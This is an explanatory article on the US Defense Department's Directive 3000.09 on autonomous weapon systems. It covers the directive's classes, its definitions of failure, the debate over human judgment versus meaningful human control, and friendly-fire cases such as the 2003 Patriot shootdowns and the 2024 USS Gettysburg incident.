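# Safeguards against failure in autonomous weapon systems: human control, malfunction and human-machine interaction

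## Autonomous weapons and the ways they fail

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further human action. For more than forty years, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and newer designs include drones that use computer vision to pick out vehicles or aircraft. Because no person approves each shot, a software fault, a jammed signal or an operator's misunderstanding can lead to an attack on the wrong target before anyone can intervene.

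Armed forces write rules to keep such errors rare and to limit the damage when they happen. The most complete public set is the United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version from 2012. Its definitions are now in common use, even among people who dislike the policy.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a use of force against a target, and soldiers often call the sequence of steps around it the kill chain. First, a sensor detects an object. A person or a computer then identifies it, for example as a fighter aircraft rather than an airliner. Next, a person or a computer selects which object to attack. The weapon then fires or, if it is a missile or a drone, steers itself into the target. Afterwards, someone assesses the result and judges whether a second attack is necessary.

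Machines have long performed some of these steps, and three fielded weapons show how much the division of labour between people and machines can vary. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target with an explosive charge. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted the earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system could keep pursuing a target after the data link had failed, but only if a person had already selected that target.

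Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, does far more by itself. The U.S. Navy's official description, *MK 15* (2021), lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among its autonomous functions. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft that have got through the fleet's other defences, and by then the crew has little time to approve targets one by one. The Navy does not give Phalanx one of the directive's labels, but the gun fits the operator-supervised class as long as the crew can stop it firing.

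The Israeli Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, finds, attacks and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the definition in the Pentagon's directive. The doubt is understandable, because whoever launches a Harpy has already chosen the kind of target. But the directive's definition depends on the difference between choosing a kind of target and selecting a particular one.

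| Step | Semi-autonomous (Switchblade 600) | Operator-supervised (Phalanx) | Autonomous without supervision (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or operator | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine or operator | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Operator | Machine, unless the operator overrides it | Machine |
| Fire | Machine or operator, at selected targets only | Machine, unless the operator stops it | Machine |
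| Assess | No bearing on the class | No bearing on the class | No bearing on the class |

### How the directive defines the classes

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset designed to let operators end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. Their operators can stop an engagement but do not approve it in advance.

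A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the munition in, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Specialists often describe the three arrangements as having a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (supervised) or out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, stresses that the classes depend on the operator's role and not on how advanced the technology is, so a crude weapon can be more autonomous than a very sophisticated one.

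Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. Under that wording, "any hostile radar in this area" is not a specific target group, so Harpy counts as autonomous.

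Some weapons count as semi-autonomous because of how soldiers use them. A "fire and forget" missile may lock on to its target only after launch, when its seeker switches on. The 2023 directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view at that moment. The missile has no information about which tank the operator chose, so if a different vehicle has driven into view, the hardware may not prevent a strike on it.

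The same weapon can also belong to different classes depending on how it is used. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Just Security notes that STM disputes this. The drone's specifications cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on what its users told it to do that day.

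### Failure and its causes

The directive defines "failure" broadly, as any loss or degradation of the function that the designers intended, or any inability of the system to perform as they meant it to. The loss may be "actual or perceived", so it also counts as a failure when a crew wrongly believes its gun has broken and switches it off. The Department of Defense gives the causes in one open-ended list, which falls into three groups.

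The first group of failures includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction. An operator who marks a friendly vehicle as hostile has made an error. In faulty interaction, the operator and the equipment may each be working normally. For example, a display might leave it unclear whether the weapon is waiting for approval or already free to fire, and a competent operator guesses wrong.

The causes of failure in the machine itself are malfunctions, software coding errors and degraded communications. A malfunction, such as a burnt-out sensor, usually affects one weapon. A coding error is present in every weapon that runs the same software, so the same circumstances can produce the same mistake across a fleet. Degraded communications may prevent an operator from reaching a weapon that is otherwise working, which matters most when the operator is trying to call off an attack.

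The longest group of causes on the list comes from the enemy and the environment. Hackers may break into the system, or an adversary may tamper with a component in the supply chain before the weapon reaches its users. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, spoofing substitutes a false signal that the system accepts as real, and a decoy imitates a target. The last item is unanticipated situations on the battlefield, in which the weapon meets something its designers did not foresee, even though nothing has broken and nobody has interfered.

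These groups overlap. Jamming, for example, is an enemy action that causes a loss of communications, and the harm that follows depends on what the software makes the weapon do when the link drops. The directive therefore treats enemy action as a normal condition of use, and requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

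### Failing to fire and hitting the wrong target

The safeguards in the 2023 directive exist to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as force directed at people or things that the commander or operator had not meant to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander targets a building because of bad intelligence and the weapon destroys it, the mistake, however serious, lies in the decision rather than the weapon. On a plain reading, that is not an unintended engagement unless the collateral damage was excessive.

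Many failures involve no unintended engagement. Suppose a missile is approaching a destroyer and the ship's gun does not fire because its radar has lost the track. The gun has failed, and sailors may die, but it has not fired on the wrong target. If the gun instead fires on a friendly helicopter, the failure is an unintended engagement. With the same sensors and software, designers cannot reduce one risk without increasing the other, because a gun that needs stronger evidence before it fires will hit fewer friendly helicopters but let more missiles through.

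The directive's safeguards are mainly meant to prevent weapons from firing when they should not. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Senior officials who review a new autonomous design must verify that it accounts for risks to non-targets.

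Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had no such sentence in its otherwise similar definition. Trials must also establish that a weapon is reliable and effective, and a weapon that never fires would not meet that requirement. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

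### What kind of rule this is

A Pentagon directive is internal policy, not a statute. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, sets the rules for such documents in *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). It reserves directives for matters that need the attention of the secretary or deputy secretary, one of whom normally signs them. Directives bind the whole department, from the military services and combatant commands to the defence agencies, but the department can direct the public and other parts of government only through published federal regulations. Directive 3000.09 therefore affects arms manufacturers through what the Pentagon will agree to develop, buy and field.

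The Pentagon can revise its own directives. Its rules call for them to be updated or cancelled within ten years, and the defense secretary can set policy by memorandum outside the usual process. The president can also order a change. On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language outlet RTVI relayed in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*.

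The Department of War now limits a directive of this type to 12 pages and does not allow it to include procedures. The 2023 text is about twice that long, so unless the department waives the rule, the rewrite will have to cut material or move some of it into a lower-ranking instruction, which an under secretary can sign.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. The requirement does not give Congress the power to block a change. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a bill that would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law, so a later secretary could not drop them alone. The law of war binds American forces whatever the directive contains.

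The 2023 directive covers design, purchase, testing and use in the field, and it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Some of these gaps are large. Mines are excluded even though they go off with no operator choosing the victim. Software that proposes targets to a commander may also be excluded if it does not count as part of a weapon system, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan military operations would fit.

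Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does require senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, though not semi-autonomous ones, before development and again before fielding.

### Four cases

The directive's definitions are easiest to judge by applying them to real weapons, including foreign ones it does not govern. In June 2025 Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Operators still selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones were therefore semi-autonomous, provided their software kept to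 the groups the operators had chosen.

Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person watches and can intervene. Used this way, an Altius is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which is semi-autonomous use. If the same drone has both modes, it counts as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive's rules on which weapons need senior approval.

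Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control. If the reports are right, it belongs in the fully autonomous class. The description of it as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so the classification depends on whether that account is accurate.

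In the hardest case, a hypothetical one, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. This is semi-autonomous use at launch because a person has selected the target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does, the drones are deciding which tanks qualify as targets, which looks like target selection by an autonomous weapon. The safer reading applies the rule on engagements that no longer match the commander's intentions. Under that rule, the swarm must stop or ask an operator, and without a radio link it has to stop.

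## Human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 has one general rule about the people who use a weapon. Designers must build both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as calling for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It rejects the interpretation, common in news reports, that a person must control each weapon by hand.

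### What the rule asks of designers, commanders and operators

The 2023 directive requires the military services and defence agencies that develop the weapons to produce tactics, doctrine and training along with the hardware and software, and to certify that operators have learned enough to exercise the required judgment. The training must cover the limits of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, because a crew can hardly judge whether to use the weapon without knowing how it behaves when the enemy interferes with it.

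Commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, approval and operator training. If a weapon was tested only in open desert, a commander who sends it into a city is probably breaking the directive, even if an operator watches it throughout. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must also take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

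The senior officials who approve certain autonomous weapons check twice whether a weapon meets the rule. Before formal development, they ask whether the design will allow enough human judgment, given how the forces plan to use the weapon. Before fielding, they ask whether it has been shown to allow enough judgment with the actual interface, doctrine and training. They therefore assess the weapon together with its crew and procedures, so the same drone could pass with one set of procedures and fail with another.

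### Judgment without a human in the loop

The United States explained the rule most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper it submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts. The group meets in Geneva to discuss possible rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. According to the paper, the rule reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make" targeting decisions. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision for the Pentagon, has since written in a War on the Rocks article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), that it is a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop.

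The American position depends on distinguishing judgment from control. The United States holds that an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively approves each strike it recommends exercises little or no judgment. Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

The working paper goes further and defends machines that take control away from people. It cites an American system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. This example only partly supports the paper's case, because the system's engineers knew in advance that every pilot would want to avoid an accidental crash, whereas a weapon's engineers cannot know whether a commander would want to attack a particular vehicle.

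The United States names the missile defence systems Phalanx, the naval Aegis and the ground-based Patriot as cases where less human involvement may be more appropriate, because a machine can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Engineers can also be fairly sure what the commander would want, since a warship's crew would want to shoot down almost anything that flies at the ship like a missile.

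The phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) argues that many people who use it never specify which loop they mean. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot is in the loop for choosing the target and firing, but not for steering the missile through the last part of its flight, when the missile's own radar guides it.

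### From design to supervision

People can exercise judgment over an attack at four points, most of them well before the weapon reaches a target. Designers decide what the sensors will accept as a target and how close the match must be. Planners then choose where the weapon may search, for how long and with what warhead. At activation, a commander decides whether those limits suit the situation. An operator can supervise a weapon that has a working data link and call off its attack if there is enough time to understand what is happening.

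*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies three forms of control that are widely accepted among diplomats in Geneva: limits on the weapon itself, limits on the environment in which forces use it, and human-machine interaction during use, which is the only one that requires a person to be watching when the weapon strikes.

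In the American view, the weapon also does not have to make legal assessments, because people can make them beforehand. The United States describes two ways to do this. A commander can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery can lawfully shell such an area. Designers can also build sensors that respond to a signature specific to military equipment, such as radar frequencies that civilian objects do not generally emit.

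The earlier people make a decision, the less they know about the resulting strike. An engineer who writes the target library may finish years before the war. A commander knows the situation at launch, but not what will have changed an hour later. The 2018 paper acknowledges that if the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, the attack may be an unintended engagement even though the weapon hits the authorised target.

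### A drone sent to hunt radars

A hypothetical commander has to clear a path for aircraft through enemy air defences. She knows which model of radar the enemy uses but not where the radars are. She launches a loitering munition to search an area of 20 by 20 kilometres for up to 40 minutes. Its receiver compares every radar signal it picks up with an onboard library of signatures, and the munition dives on the first one that matches. It has no data link, so nobody can call it back.

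Like Harpy, the munition counts as autonomous when used this way, but it would be semi-autonomous if she fired it at a radar she had already located. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a United States paper, treats that second use as raising no new legal issue, since the electronics only help the missile find the target its operator meant to hit. It also warns that a weapon developed for one kind of use might cause unanticipated problems in another. Good test results against located radars would therefore give the commander little evidence of how the munition would perform in an open search.

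She makes no decision about any particular radar, so if her launch is to count as a judgment about the attack, the judgment has to be about everything the munition might hit in that box during those 40 minutes. The United States listed what such a commander should consider in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020):

- the civilians and civilian objects in the area while the weapon is operating
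- how well the weapon selects and engages military objectives
- the danger to civilians when it hits a valid target
- how many valid targets the area contains
- how well any precautions will work

The list belongs to the law of war's rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. It is also a good test of whether someone has actually judged an attack.

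The commander has to know which objects match the munition's target signature. The signature may identify a model of radar without showing who owns it. If a neutral neighbour or an ally operates the same model within range, the munition can match the signature correctly and still destroy the wrong radar. The commander also needs to know whether the enemy uses decoy transmitters, which would waste the munition or, worse, draw it towards a place full of people.

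A box of 400 square kilometres is not itself a military objective, so she cannot use the headquarters argument and must rely entirely on the munition's ability to tell the right radars from other transmitters. The time limit matters because her information becomes outdated as the search continues. The munition has no data link, so a ceasefire in the tenth minute will not stop a strike in the thirtieth, and a six-hour search would allow a strike much longer after a ceasefire. After 40 minutes, the munition must abandon the search because it cannot get further instructions from an operator.

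Even a munition that never misidentified a radar could kill civilians, because a receiver tuned to radar signals cannot detect a school next door. In an ordinary strike on a known site, the commander can look at the site before deciding. With this kind of munition, she has to estimate where in the search area the enemy is likely to put its radars. She might accept a strike in an empty field and refuse one beside a hospital, but once she launches, the munition could strike in either place.

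The error rate measured in trials is usually a rate per object examined, but the commander needs to know the chance that a particular launch will hit the wrong target. The two can be very different, as some hypothetical numbers show.

Suppose the munition recognises 95 percent of the enemy radars it examines and wrongly matches 1 percent of other transmitters. The box contains two enemy radars and 50 other transmitters, such as weather and shipping radars. On average, the munition would make 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct matches and 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false ones. False matches would therefore make up 0.5 ÷ (1.9 + 0.5), or about 21 percent, of the total, so roughly one strike in five would hit the wrong target even though the munition correctly rejects 99 percent of civilian transmitters.

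The result depends heavily on the area. If the commander draws a smaller box with the same two enemy radars and only five other transmitters, the share of false matches falls below 3 percent. If her intelligence is out of date, and there is only an even chance that a single enemy radar is still in the large box, the share rises to just over half. The munition is the same in all three cases, but the information about the area differs. The commander has or can obtain that information, but the manufacturer does not have it.

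The number of valid targets belongs on the American list because it affects safety as well as whether the mission is worthwhile. A search with few real targets and many innocent transmitters is dangerous even with a good sensor.

The 2019 paper also examines when it is reasonable to rely on a machine's classification of something as a military target. It considers how the machine's rate of false positives compares with a person's at the same task, what other evidence there is, and how urgently someone must decide. These questions also arise before launch. If the commander can wait an hour for a reconnaissance aircraft to locate the radar, she can select that radar herself and avoid most of the uncertainty, but if friendly aircraft are already under fire, people may die while she waits.

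A commander who has answers to these questions has made a judgment about the attack, though a coarser one than she could make about an attack on a known radar. If she knows only that the Pentagon has approved the munition, she has judged very little. She would resemble the operator who approves strikes by reflex, except that she approves once, before the flight, instead of at each target.

The best argument for allowing the launch is a comparison with older weapons. The United States notes that soldiers can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy any specific tank, and that a new autonomous system might discriminate better than a marked minefield or an artillery barrage. That is plausible for the radar-hunting weapon. But the directive excludes mines from its scope, so they are an odd benchmark for the human judgment it requires.

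### How meaningful human control differs

Many governments and campaign groups prefer another standard, meaningful human control. During the Geneva talks in April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that nearly every state wanted to keep human control over the use of force, although a few referred to human intervention or judgment instead. Some states had added words such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control must be real.

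Supporters of this standard would also deny that someone who presses a button reflexively has meaningful control, so the American example of such a person does not refute the standard. In their review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic defend the word "control", arguing that it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Both sides want a person to exercise judgment, but they disagree about whether that person must also be able to act on each attack.

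The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked for the more demanding version, human control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack". The American rule does not specify when the judgment must take place or how many strikes one decision may cover. Whether a commander controls each attack depends on what counts as an attack. The United States observed in its 2019 paper that one firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. With the radar hunter, the commander controls the attack if it is the launch, but not if it is the dive, which happens up to 40 minutes later at a place she did not choose.

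The standards also differ in what happens to a weapon that does not meet them. Campaigners want to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control. The directive requires designers to meet its standard and senior officials to verify that certain weapons do, but it does not identify any type of weapon that could never meet it.

Supporters of human control also disagree about how far a ban should reach. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* describes a narrower mandate, which covers only weapons that target people and excludes missile defence and other weapons aimed at equipment. These proposals would have quite different consequences for weapons that exist or are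 easy to build.

| Weapon | Appropriate human judgment | Control over each individual attack | Human control only where people are the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a target its operator selected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Phalanx with a crew able to stop it | Allowed | Depends on whether the power to stop it counts as control | Not covered |
| Radar hunter without a data link | Allowed if senior officials approve it | Ruled out, unless the launch counts as the attack | Not covered |
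| Drone that selects and attacks soldiers by itself | Allowed if senior officials approve it | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The narrow mandate's weakness is that it covers only weapons that target people. It would not apply to a munition that homes in on an air-defence radar's antenna, even though the munition may kill the radar's crew. It also would not apply to a drone that attacks tanks.

A strict reading of "each individual attack" has the opposite problem, since it covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The United States points to the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which attacks radars, and to SMArt 155 artillery shells. Both can sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. Horowitz said on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. A ban based on that reading would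 require many of them to give up existing weapons, which may be right but is a larger demand than forgoing a future technology.

American officials also object to "control" in principle. In the 2018 paper, they argue that treaties on the conduct of war aim to protect civilians, and that control over a weapon is only one means to that end. They add that people remain responsible for their decisions whether or not they steer the weapon by hand. The second point is correct, but the United States also holds that commanders should answer for what they could have known at the time, and that accidental harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war. If a coding error sends the radar hunter into an airport's weather radar, the commander may be responsible without there being any violation to punish her for. The same can happen with an ordinary missile, though the commander at least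 chose where to aim it.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Critics of the American rule object mainly to the word "appropriate". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, points out that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch adds that it is unclear who will decide what level is appropriate. During the 2016 talks, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* had already found it unclear how much human judgment the United States thought necessary for an individual attack to be permissible.

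The United States replies that the vagueness is intentional. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. The 2018 paper adds that the level also varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, takes a similar approach to the law of war. It argues that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, not which technology they use.

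The example of the radar-hunting munition partly supports the reply. With the same munition and a single human decision at launch, the share of false matches ranged from under 3 percent to more than half, depending on the area and the intelligence. A fixed rule requiring only that one decision would allow launches where most matches are false, while a rule requiring a person to confirm every target would forbid even those where under 3 percent are.

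But a standard can vary with circumstances and still include clear guidance on how to apply it. Drivers know the speed limits on motorways and school streets even though they differ. The directive does not specify whether a one-in-five chance of hitting the wrong transmitter is acceptable, how old the commander's intelligence may be, or how large the search area can be before a launch is no longer a judgment about an attack. Two conscientious officers could agree on every fact about the mission and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the rule.

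The senior reviewers approve a type of weapon and a concept for using it, but a commander decides where it will search in a particular operation. She makes that decision under the law of war and whatever doctrine and rules of engagement her superiors have issued. Doctrine and rules of engagement could set the numerical limits the directive lacks, such as a maximum search time or a minimum distance from an airport. The directive requires doctrine to exist but does not require it to contain such limits.

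Just Security calls the term "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. The word "meaningful" does not specify how much a person must know, how long they must have to decide, or whether a veto is enough. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, tried to make it more precise by setting out levels of control adapted from research on how people work with machines. Such levels make it easier to describe who does what at the moment of attack, but they help less with the radar-hunting weapon, where the danger depends heavily on what the commander knew before launch.

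The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft US defence bill for 2027 would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to NOTUS, however, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

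## The interface and the operator

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not define "appropriate" human judgment, but it does set three requirements for the human-machine interface, meaning the displays, alerts and controls an operator uses to understand and command a weapon. The requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a missile battery must meet them even if its crew approves every launch.

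### What the displays and controls must do

The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly showing which actions the operators must perform and which the system will perform. An operator who wrongly believes that an air-defence console is waiting for approval will expect a prompt that never comes. A trained operator could overlook a small mode label in the corner of the screen at three in the morning, after someone on the previous shift has changed the mode. The label might still satisfy an inspector, because any trained operator could explain what it means.

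Because the directive refers to trained operators, how well this requirement works depends on their training. A display that is clear to people who took the full course may confuse a replacement who took a shortened one.

The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status". The crew should at least be able to see whether the weapon is working and what it is doing. But a display can show that every component is switched on without showing whether their information is reliable. An aircraft that does not answer a radio query may be hostile, or it may be friendly with a broken transponder, and the two can look identical on a screen.

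Finally, trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. A procedure that is clear in the manual can still fail if the person who notices a mistake is not at the controls, or if nobody is sure who may order a halt. It also fails if the weapon hits before anyone can complete the procedure.

A related provision calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. The directive does not specify that these people include the operator, so an engineer who can reconstruct an error a week later might be enough to meet the requirement.

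The military services certify the training and must review it periodically, but the directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or refresher interval. Senior officials also check the three interface requirements before fielding, but only for weapons that need their approval. Supervised defences against missile attack, whose crews have made some of the best-documented mistakes, are largely exempt from that review but must still meet the requirements.

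### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries had the job of shooting down ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, one battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces how this happened.

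The aircraft's identification friend or foe system (IFF), a transponder that answers coded radio queries, had passed a check before the engines started. The navigator also checked the switches during the flight. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF but did not know they needed to use it.

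As the Tornado began its descent, at about 17,900 feet, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

The crew queried the track and got no reply. Their equipment for sending encrypted queries was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, as the rules of engagement for self-defence allowed.

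If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a bad choice against a real missile, and the crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets.

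The symbol on the screen was easy to understand but wrong. Nothing in this account suggests that the crew misread the screen, but they lacked feedback on how weak the evidence behind the symbol was. The computer was also working as programmed, unlike in 1991, when a clock fault caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Scud.

The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained, so the kind of certificate the directive now requires would not have helped much. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and gave too little attention to false alarms and threats specific to Iraq.

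On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, also killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, lists two misclassifications in the shootdowns, one as an anti-radiation missile and one as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second was evidently White's jet. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which bombed a radar in response.

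The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot crews had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny misclassification rate could produce a few disasters. Counting the nine missiles and the two aircraft, about 18 percent of the targets the crews fired at were friendly.

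Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which the panel thought necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. It recommended more operator involvement, which would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operators gain little from using IFF to check the system's classification of a target if transponders often fail to respond.

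### Vincennes and the opposite mistake

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

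They use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. That description fits best if the crew knew what the system had found and chose not to believe it. If they simply misread the altitude, the interface was more to blame. An operator who has to compare successive numbers to work out whether an aircraft is climbing can get it wrong even when every number is right. Distrust of the system calls for training in when to trust it, while misreading calls for a better display.

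Either way, Vincennes makes the Patriot lesson harder to apply. Teaching crews to doubt their computers might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general trust or suspicion.

### Gettysburg in 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg also had Aegis, in a far more advanced version than the one on Vincennes. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, Gettysburg was directing air defence for an American carrier group in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were coming in to land. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the ship's version of Aegis one of the most modern in service and said this made the mistake even more puzzling.

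Both launches came within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but it shows that a human decision gives little protection when the person making it misunderstands the situation.

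The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the ship's IFF was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know it. It also found that the data link that shares aircraft positions across the group had failed repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and did not restore it until shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

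An "unknown" label does not mislead an operator who knows that IFF is down. If she thinks it is working, she may take the label to mean that the aircraft was queried and did not reply. The Tornado's transponder failure misled the Patriot crew in much the same way, although that fault was in the aircraft and this one was on the ship that fired.

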